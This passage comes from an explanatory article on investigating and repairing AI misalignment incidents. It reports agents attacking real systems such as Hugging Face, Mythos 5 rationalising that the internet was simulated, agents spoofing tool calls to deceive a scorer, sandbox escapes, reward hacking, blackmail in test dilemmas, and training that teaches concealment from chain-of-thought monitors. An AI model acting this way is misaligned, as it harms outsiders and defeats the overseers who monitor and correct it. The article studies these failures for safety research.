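(0.99 × 0.2) / (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 95%.

The same website now looks almost certainly simulated, although the model has reasoned correctly from what it was told. Real models don't necessarily reason this neatly, and Opus 4.7 continued its attack even after recognising that the systems were real, so the wording of the prompt only partly explains what happened.

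Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the sandbox, and it doesn't imply that everything the model can reach is fictional. It also makes a violation easier to interpret, because a model that goes online has disobeyed an instruction.

For security, neither sentence counts as a barrier. A thief stealing weights will ignore the prompt, and so may a model that an attacker has taken over. Only the network controls can reliably stop them. For alignment, the instruction is a useful safeguard because a well-trained model should follow it, but it also changes what the test measures. AISI did not tell its agents how they could use the internet, so it learned that some would target real people when nobody had told them not to. If AISI adds that instruction, future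 tests will be safer, but it will learn less about how the same models behave when a user forgets to include it.

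## Investigating a failure after it happens

If the bakery's agent sends £4,000 to a stranger's account, the baker will first want a security investigator to find out where the money went, how the payment got past the checks and what else the agent did. An alignment investigator needs the same facts, but also asks what the agent believed about the account and why it paid. The agent may have mistaken the account for a dummy one or believed that the baker had approved it. It may also have had doubts and paid anyway, because payment closed the invoice. These explanations would all leave the same bank records but could lead to very different behaviour in future.

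### What happened and why it happened

Hugging Face's response to the attack by OpenAI's agents shows how much a security team can do without knowing the attacker's reasons. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which let its staff reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. They closed the two flaws that had let the attacker in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. None of these repairs required knowing which model had attacked, which the company still didn't know when it published the disclosure on 16 July.

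In its own investigation, OpenAI similarly aimed to reconstruct the agents' activity, understand why its safeguards had failed and prevent a recurrence. It hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, and brought in METR and Redwood Research to study the models' behaviour.

METR had published a proposal for independent investigations of this kind on 28 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask which "motives" drove a model's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Investigators can test which changes to a model's situation would have changed its actions, even though nobody knows how far models have motives in the human sense.

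Anthropic investigated its own incidents after its first explanation proved too simple. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. The main evidence for this belief was that Claude had said so in its chain of thought. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. By then, it had used four methods to study three of the incidents, and was most concerned about the one in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package.

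### Reading the chain of thought

The investigators began by comparing what Mythos 5 wrote with what it did over 1,881 actions. At action 81, it encountered the package repository's bot protection and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it wrote that uploading the package to the real repository would be unacceptable, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. When security companies' scanners later installed the package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

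Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the system was real by showing each tool output from the run to separate copies of the model, without the preceding record. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be such evidence. During the run, the model had clearly identified it only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It described the outputs as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and didn't address whether the system was real in the other 27%.

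The difference between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. The copies had to answer a question that the model could ignore during the run, and they had not seen the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access. That statement gave Mythos 5 a good reason to be sceptical at first, but enough contrary evidence should have changed its mind. Suppose it was initially 99% sure that the internet was simulated, and each new piece of evidence was four times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. If the pieces were independent, the probability that the internet was real would be

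4⁵ / (4⁵ + 99) ≈ 91%

after only five of them. Mythos 5 could object that an elaborate enough simulation would produce all the same evidence, so the pieces were not independent. However, a model that relies on this explanation for everything it sees will have great difficulty discovering that it is wrong.

Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real. Five times, after seeing signs that it was, the model wrote that its next step would work either way. It made none of these remarks while considering a harmful action, so they are only weak evidence that it didn't care whether the internet was real. Anthropic also cautions that models don't write down everything they are thinking.

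### Asking follow-up questions

Anthropic could also cut the record off at any action, insert a question from a human and see how the model answered. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, around action 70, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect the real world. That figure had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package around action 1,400.

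The figure rose again to about 40% after a context compaction, which replaces much of the earlier record with a summary so that the model can keep working. A summary adds no new evidence about whether the internet is real, so the jump suggests that the model's answers depended partly on how much of its previous reasoning was still in its context.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. Mythos 5 normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but this rose to 27% when the question was described as a private note that its operators would not read. When it admitted some risk, the investigators asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to 1% or 2% when asked to justify continuing.

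Anthropic concludes that at least one of the contradictory answers did not honestly report the model's beliefs. The model may instead have had no stable belief to report. The method depends on the model knowing why it acted and answering faithfully. Anthropic found that general questions often got different answers from pointed ones. A question about harm may also prompt the model to consider something it had not been thinking about.

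### Looking for unspoken doubts

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. The model explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%), the autoencoders' descriptions of its activations indicated that the environment was real. For example, the model wrote about a simulated payment page while the autoencoders described a real one. To interpret the 19%, researchers would need to know how often the autoencoders give such descriptions when a model really is in a simulation.

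A second tool, the template lens, compares an activation with the average activation that precedes a particular word in a large collection of text. A high score for "perhaps" means the activation resembles those that usually come before "perhaps". The sentences that called the environment simulated expressed no uncertainty, but words expressing uncertainty had elevated scores at 11.6% of their token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

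The autoencoder also suggested that the model was rationalising in 103 of 2,430 follow-up answers (4%). It sometimes described the model as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic's innocent explanation is that the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so the autoencoder may simply have described that text.

Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, because autoencoders can produce false details and the template lens scores only single words. It generally trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers more, since researchers have more experience interpreting them. This caution is reasonable with new tools, but researchers' experience with the chain of thought did not prevent the mistaken account in July.

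### Changing the record and running it again

Resampling tests what might have caused an action without relying on the model's explanation. Investigators run the model many times from the original record and from a copy edited at a chosen point, then compare how often it takes the action. If the model takes the action in a share p₀ of runs from the original record and p₁ of runs from the edited copy, the estimated effect of the edit is p₁ − p₀.

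Anthropic resampled Mythos 5 from action 58, when it was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. At action 67, adding evidence that the target was real, such as real certificate information, raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs with or without this evidence, so p₁ − p₀ was close to zero. Evidence that the target was fake made no significant difference to its actions either.

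Unambiguous evidence had a much larger effect. When the preceding tool output stated that the target was on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

The investigators also tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The original prompt had set no such limits. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in 55%, 45% and 40% when it came one, two and three turns earlier. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic suspects that a similar "momentum effect" influenced how the model interpreted new evidence. If instructions in an opening prompt lose influence in the same way, telling a model not to use the internet may offer little protection late in a long task.

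These experiments can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and some of the edited runs used another Claude model to simulate tool outputs. The experiments also started from a record that already contained misbehaviour, which the model may have just continued. AI graders classified most of the results, and Anthropic could not check them all by hand. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

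### The same methods on other incidents

In another incident, Anthropic's internal research model stopped attacking a company after recognising that it was real. A security log would record this as restraint. But when Anthropic resampled the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If each further set of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the probability that it would stop within 120 actions would be

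1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 49%.

If whatever kept it going also affected its later decisions, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

This model tried harder than Mythos 5 to find out whether the internet was real, using about 50,000 tokens. It still misread much of the evidence, judging 31% of it real when a separate copy judged 66% real. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. Both results suggest that having no way to give up contributed to the attacks.

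Claude Opus 4.7 had a different misunderstanding. It said in 89% of answers that its target was a real company, but in 75% it also said it was authorised to access the system. Adding evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often it continued to interact with the site, which went from 69% of runs to about 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, mostly reading data or public pages, and a firmer message from the operator reduced it to zero. A security report could describe what both Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 did as unauthorised access to real systems, but Opus 4.7 stopped in response to evidence that it lacked permission rather than evidence that the company was real.

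### What "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" mean

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment. The first is biased reasoning, in which a model selectively interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions. The second is recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Neither term implies that the model wanted to harm anyone. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned exercises, that they tried to conceal what they had done, or that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning.

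The case that Mythos 5 was reckless is stronger, because it doesn't require investigators to establish exactly what the model believed. Even if Mythos 5 sincerely thought there was only a 5% chance that its targets were real, completing an exercise would not justify that risk of attacking strangers.

The evidence for biased reasoning can be interpreted in more ways. Mythos 5 may have made an honest mistake, since its prompt said it had no internet access and many of its training environments were simulations. Its response to unambiguous evidence fits this explanation. But it was more candid in private answers and retreated under questioning, which suggests it may have been rationalising. The changes after compactions could also mean it had no settled belief and was largely continuing the account it had already written. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a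 model to hold a belief.

Anthropic also searched for a cause in training. A classifier found milder forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in it. This suggests that training did not consistently reward the behaviour. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation. These cases were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had no available solution. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

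### Recreating the behaviour in simulations

To study these tendencies in more than a handful of transcripts, Anthropic built the hacking exercise that is now part of its audits. The exercise has no permitted solution, and Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. In a separate test, models were given software tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox.

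| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise, but no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. Anthropic doubts that the test can rank models precisely, because the results depend on how the automated auditor works. As with other audits designed to provoke misbehaviour, the rates can't be used to estimate how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

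Models were correct when they said the exercise was simulated, which also makes the failure harder to investigate. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it appeared to treat the whole environment as fake. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but thought the people or organisations it encountered were bots or actors. The two newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to decide that the environment was simulated, and less likely to cause severe harm when they did. Their remaining harmful actions all followed that decision. These actions could reflect biased reasoning or a justified inference from clues such as messages that an AI model had obviously written.

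Anthropic also recreated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This result supports the idea that reward hacking in training can lead to more serious misbehaviour, although it does not show what caused the original attack.

### Six days at OpenAI

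Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated that attack. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, spoke with nine researchers in some depth, and received unredacted transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. They took no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis.

OpenAI initially gave the investigators a selection of transcripts, which grew to about 285. To check whether these covered most of the attack, the investigators tried to trace a random sample of messages on the agents' shared board to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They traced only three of 15 messages about Hugging Face, and OpenAI later traced three more. OpenAI then supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced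 93 to the exact action in which an agent wrote them and found likely authors for six others.

The investigators found that most of the agents were more interested in learning how the cybersecurity benchmark's scoring program worked than in stealing the benchmark's solutions, the motive first reported. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to generate the answers anyway, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI did not run such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

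An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The analysis identified the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

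The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One justified joining in by writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to.

### Transcripts that could be wrong

Some agents had tampered with the records the investigators needed. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained spoofed tool calls, where the transcript showed a command or result that differed from what had happened. The agents developed this technique to deceive the scorer they imagined was reading their transcripts. Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but couldn't rule out more sophisticated cases that were harder to detect. Many transcripts were also missing some activity, often because an agent's computing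 environment had reset.

Security investigators routinely consider whether an intruder has altered the logs. In this case, investigators needed to check the agents' explanations, as well as their actions, against other evidence.

The investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no evidence that the model had deliberately misled them, but doubted that they would have noticed if it had.

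The investigators could not question or resample the main model because OpenAI had restricted it after the attack, even for its own researchers. This prevented the kind of experiments that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5. The investigators could study the reasons the agents wrote down, but could not test whether a clearer rule or a way to abandon an impossible task would have stopped them. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the extent of the security breach and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

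OpenAI could remove non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. The investigators say they noted any redaction that removed information important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they considered how the report might affect companies' willingness to invite outsiders in future. A commenter on the LessWrong version went too far in arguing that OpenAI's control over the text and future access meant the report was not independent at all. The investigators disclosed these terms and published serious criticisms of the agents' behaviour. But the investigation's scope was narrow, and it left open important questions that only OpenAI has had the access to answer.

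### When safeguards block the investigators

To analyse the attack, Hugging Face first sent the logs to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and malicious code. According to Hugging Face, the safeguards could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from someone carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

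Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra had the same problem inside OpenAI. The company's cybersecurity classifiers interfered with their work until it gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without those classifiers. They considered this access crucial to the investigation.

Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. The safeguards can prevent many attacks, but an emergency is a bad time for defenders to discover that they cannot use a model. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to test their chosen models on real malicious material in advance and keep a local model available. Alignment investigators can use a substitute model to help read the records, but they still need access to the original model to run experiments on why it acted as it did.

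## Fixing a failure and deciding what to publish

Once investigators know why the bakery's agent paid a stranger, its developer has to stop it from doing so again. To fix a flaw in ordinary software, engineers change the code responsible, repeat the attack, and rerun older tests to check that nothing else broke. But no single line of code makes a model hide doubts about an invoice, so the developer has to retrain it, which changes many weights at once.

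The retrained agent may pass the test it used to fail because it has lost the tendency to hide doubts, because it has learned to report them only in situations that resemble the test, or because it still hides them in a way the test doesn't detect. The test result alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### When a detector becomes part of the reward

Suppose the agent hides a doubt in 100 of every 1,000 training tasks, and a detector catches 90 of them. In those 90, the agent words the doubt so vaguely that the baker would miss it. In the other ten, it leaves the doubt out, so the detector finds nothing to flag. This detector is good for measurement, because the developer can estimate from 90 flags that there are about 100 cases.

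The developer then makes the detector part of the reward by subtracting a penalty for every flag. Honest reports score 0.5 on average, because some of them lead to complaints. Concealment that the detector misses scores 1, because the invoice closes quietly, and concealment that it flags scores 0. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each round of training multiplies the frequency of a behaviour by e^score, then rescales the frequencies so that they add up to 100%. After n rounds, the three behaviours occur in the proportions

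900·e^(0.5n) honest : 90 flagged : 10·e^n missed.

| | Honest reports | Flagged concealment | Missed concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| After nine rounds | 50% | 0.06% | 50% |
| After nine rounds, if honest reports also score 1 | 98.9% | 0.001% | 1.1% |

With the original scores, concealment rises from 10% of tasks to 50%, while the detector's flags almost disappear. The detector still recognises vague wording as well as before, but it now catches only about one in 900 cases of concealment. This can happen without the agent knowing about the detector or intending to evade it, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

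In the last row, the developer also corrects the scoring so that honest reports earn as much as successful concealment, and concealment falls to about 1%. The detector's reading is close to zero with or without this correction, so the developer can't use it to tell a successful repair from a disastrous one.

### Experiments on training against monitors

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early demonstration in March 2025. They penalised a model during reinforcement learning when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. The penalty could remove these signs faster than the cheating itself, leaving a model that still cheated but whose reasoning looked innocent.

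Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, tested how much a developer can learn from a low score after such training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write short programs and rewarded it for passing one visible test. The model could cheat by writing a program that just returned the answer that test expected. This kind of cheating needs no reasoning, so Zhou and Tao penalised the model for settling on its answer too early. They measured this by cutting its reasoning short, making it answer immediately and comparing that answer with its eventual one.

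After training with this penalty, the median suspicion score was zero in all six runs. Yet the model cheated in 9% to 16% of its answers in three runs and in 88% to 94% in the other three. Runs that differed only in their random seed could end at either extreme. The models that cheated most had learned to begin with generic planning and filler, which delayed the answer until after the cut. A single run without a monitor ended with 98% cheating, so the penalty may have helped in half the runs. But Zhou and Tao could identify those runs only by checking the programs against tests that were not used in the reward.

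Three more runs used an activation probe, and all ended with at least 95% cheating. The probe had passed a preliminary check, but during training the software applied it at a different point in the text, where its score was almost zero from the start. A developer watching only the score would have mistaken this engineering error for success. These experiments used one small model and few runs, so they show that the problem can occur, but not how often it would in a large developer's training.

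Reasoning can also become less informative even when nobody penalises it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, gave three models tasks whose rewards contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward favoured answers that exceeded it. The models learned to write up to three times the limit while still discussing in their chains of thought how to stay within it. Across three tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating.

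A partial remedy is to have another model describe what the reward seems to favour and add that description to the prompt during training. Models trained this way mentioned the real reward much more often. One wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution". Such statements make the cheating easier to find, but the developer still has to correct the reward.

Penalising a model's final answer might also affect its chain of thought. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* tests this by penalising a model for using the word "detector" in its output and checking whether the word also appears less often in its chain of thought.

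Evidence from larger models is somewhat reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found no material decline in how well a monitor could predict a model's behaviour over two large reinforcement learning runs, but OpenAI warned that two runs could not rule out a decline at larger scales. Yan and Hewitt deliberately rewarded the opposite of what their prompts asked for, which real training presumably does much less often.

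### Anthropic's repairs to its training

Anthropic tries to keep the chain of thought out of the reward but has repeatedly included it by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes.

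Redwood argues that someone inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward would probably have found the larger error. The chance of seeing at least one bad episode would have been 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. For the smaller error, the chance would have been at most 1%. An automated check could cover far more episodes by altering only the chain of thought and testing whether the score changes.

OpenAI found the same kind of mistake in its own training and investigated whether it had done any damage. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of episodes, and OpenAI found no measurable effect on the scores or on how well monitors could read the model. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* concludes that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern. But if the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of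 the affected episodes, or 15 in every million overall, and had lost reward only in those episodes, it could have learned to stop mentioning the goal without changing OpenAI's overall measurements. The review estimates a roughly 3% chance that training suppressed evidence of this general kind.

Anthropic has fixed some failures without training against a detector. In February 2026, it noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also earning reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version that had not learned these habits, and changed the training environments (the tasks and the programs that score them).

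A rollback uses the evidence of cheating for a single decision, so it puts far less pressure on a model to evade detection than a penalty in every episode would. Some pressure remains, and Redwood warns that selecting against the reward hacking that developers observe may favour kinds they are less likely to notice.

By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. During the month-long freeze in April, it flagged more than 10% of them, rebuilt the underlying software, set a common specification for rewards and required a new certificate for every repaired environment. That month, Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not measured how well its checks worked before training, and that they had missed some faulty environments.

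As a backup, it uses inoculation prompting, which means explicitly requesting, in the training prompt, the behaviour the developer wants to prevent. In Anthropic's example, a model trained on demonstrations of cheating did not learn to cheat if the training prompts had included a request to cheat. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to follow an instruction that will be absent in ordinary use.

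After that summer's incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and added a live classifier for attempts to escape the sandbox. If ending a flagged task led to a low score, the classifier would become part of the reward, so Anthropic modified it to avoid rewarding evasion. This is hard to achieve completely, because even if a developer leaves every flagged episode out of training, any cheating the classifier misses is still rewarded.

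Anthropic also tested how flawed environments can affect a model if nobody removes them. It trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that models had exploited in earlier training or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations based partly on the 2026 incidents, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. It also tampered with its own reward, repeatedly tried to get past safety monitoring and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training, and several released models, did not misbehave as much.

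In tests without a clear grader, the model appeared aligned, so an ordinary audit could easily have passed it. This fits reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what will be rewarded (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). Because all 80 environments were exploitable, the experiment doesn't show how much damage a few exploitable ones would do in a normal training run. It is still a strong reason to repair environments before training. An environment is ordinary software, so engineers can reproduce a flaw in its scoring, patch it and test it again.

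### Training on cases like the test

Developers can also try to fix a failure by training the model on examples of good behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why* after finding that Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged work in fictional dilemmas. They generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept the responses in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on those responses.

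The first set of about 10,000 examples reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Responses that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%. But the training did not improve results on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of fix risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received training of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

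The team got better results with a different dataset, in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the model gave careful advice. About 3 million tokens of this data improved test results as much as roughly 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model did better on a wider audit. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its responses to follow its constitution more closely, misbehaviour stayed at 19%. Because these conversations looked nothing like the test, the improvement is better evidence that the model's general behaviour had changed.

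In response to the incidents of 2026, Anthropic ran a similar experiment and found that adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. It suspects that this explains part of the improvement in its newest models.

AI agents can now search for such repairs. Anthropic had Claude develop training methods to fix ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery, then tested the best methods on benchmarks Claude had not seen. The methods still worked, including on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours repairing an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its method closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic has not tested whether the gains from these methods survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

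A monitoring model also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts from this research. If an agent can obtain the answers to the test used to evaluate its repair, a good score is weak evidence about the repaired model.

### When adversarial training helps

Adversarial training uses the same approach as Kutasov's first experiment, but the added examples are attacks. Developers train the model on the attacks they know about and hope it also resists the rest of A, the set of attacks within an attacker's means.

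This suits security well. If a fraudster's email tricks the bakery's agent, training on that email and a thousand variations may block it for every customer and force the fraudster to find a new method. Kutasov and colleagues also consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as a single jailbreak. A defence can be worthwhile even if it never covers all of A. Because perfect protection is difficult, Anthropic's 2024 work on "rapid response" proposes learning to block each new class of jailbreak soon after it appears.

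Retraining a classifier on material from attackers gives them a chance to poison it. Anthropic has studied when a backdoor planted in a safety classifier this way could go undetected in testing. Teams should therefore record where the training examples came from and check the new classifier on clean data.

For alignment, adversarial training helps when the model fails because it lacked good examples. It can do harm when the model has learned to distinguish tests from real use, because every new test example gives it more practice. Hubinger and colleagues saw a version of this in their sleeper agents, whose backdoor became harder to find after adversarial training. The developer needs to check the repaired model on situations produced by a different method, and ideally on records from real use, because new tests from the same generator may share the clues the model learned to recognise in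 the first set.

### Publishing a vulnerability

Security researchers have an established practice for publishing flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair, often 90 days, and then publishes the details. Users can then see why they should install the repair, makers of similar products can check their own code, and slow companies face pressure to act. Publishing does less harm after most users have installed the repair, because the attack no longer works on them.

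AI developers can follow much of this practice. Anthropic notified everyone affected by its models' attacks, described the incidents publicly and released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident for other researchers to study. Jailbreaks are harder to handle this way because one method may work on several companies' models, and nobody can update every copy of an open-weight model. Still, the finder can warn the main developers before publishing and withhold the exact prompts.

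Publishing an alignment test never becomes harmless. If Anthropic published all its audit scenarios, they could end up in the training data of every later model. They would then be least reliable for testing the models that developers most need to assess.

### Tests that leak into training data

Contamination is already a serious problem for tests of ability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, on 20 public benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models reproduced other questions from the same benchmark and their correct answers.

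One of the four models, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96% of the problems in a coding test called HumanEval, including a spelling mistake in one of them. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The adjusted scores may be too low, since a model might have solved some leaked questions anyway, but the original scores can't be trusted as a ranking.

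Developers can remove test questions from their training data if they know what to look for. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a search for material related to 30 benchmarks, including paraphrases and translations. The search removed only 0.09% of the training samples, but these matched 6% of the benchmark questions. Developers can't search this way for a test they have never seen. As *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out, contamination looks like real progress on every measurement made during training. Detecting it requires an outside check, such as a withheld version of the test or questions written after the developer collected the data.

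Security tests lose value too. *Gate AI* (2026) says public collections of prompt injections are almost certainly in the training data of any modern detector built on a language model. A high score may therefore overstate how well a detector handles new attacks. But real attackers reuse old methods, so a detector that has memorised them is still useful. New attacks also keep providing fresh test material.

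Contamination can distort the result of an alignment test in either direction. A model that recognises a published blackmail scenario may behave well because it knows the expected answer. It may also learn bad behaviour from descriptions of it. In an Anthropic experiment, training on documents about reward hacking made a model more likely to reward hack. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by using models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail test. This works for research on older models, but a developer can't use it to audit a new one.

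### Open methods and secret tests

Cryptographers publish their methods and keep only the keys secret, because a method that many experts have attacked deserves more trust. Alignment researchers can similarly publish the software for an audit and withhold the scenarios. Anthropic has released Petri and the models in AuditBench, so outsiders can look for weaknesses in the methods and smaller developers can use them without building their own.

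The comparison with cryptography is limited because a new random key has no connection to the old one, while new scenarios written by the same program may resemble its earlier ones. Redwood Research warns that training on material generated in the same way as a test could make a model better at recognising the test, even if no scenario appears in both. Auditors therefore have to keep some of their methods for creating scenarios secret, as well as the scenarios themselves, and change those methods over time.

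Keeping a test secret also does not protect it from overuse. Suppose a developer tries 20 repairs that don't work, and each has a 5% chance of passing a held-out test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Developers should therefore use one test while choosing a repair and save another for the final decision. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) lists related proposals, including encrypted benchmarks and tests that their makers release only once.

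The case for secrecy is stronger if someone inside the company might poison a model, for example to give it a secret loyalty. If an audit catches 90% of poisoned models and its results for different models are independent, an insider who has never seen the audit and gets one attempt has a 10% chance of success. With a private copy of the audit, the insider could prepare 22 poisoned models, test each one, and have about a 90% chance that at least one would pass. Limiting who can run the full audit, and recording every run, would make this much harder. The same precautions would help if the insider were a misaligned AI agent working on its successor.

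But the more people a developer excludes, the fewer can notice that an audit is weak. Anthropic's safety staff found several of the errors described above because they could inspect the training process in detail. This is even harder for outsiders. When Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's investigation, it could not judge how much the accidental training mattered without knowing the total amount of reinforcement learning, which OpenAI considers commercially sensitive. OpenAI added information to its post to answer Redwood's other most important questions. Redwood found the post reasonable if readers trust OpenAI, but not convincing if they assume the company might be selective with its evidence.

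A developer can reduce this drawback by letting a few outside reviewers see the secret tests and publish their judgement of them. Before the audit, it could also publish a cryptographic hash of the tests, which is a short code calculated from the test files. The developer could later use the hash to prove that nobody had changed the tests to suit the result, but not that the tests were any good.

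Anthropic already gives some outside reviewers access to text it removes from its public risk reports, and asks them whether each removal was justified. It also makes that text available to its technical employees generally, which helps them find mistakes. But details of an audit that a poisoned model has to pass would need to be limited to far fewer people.
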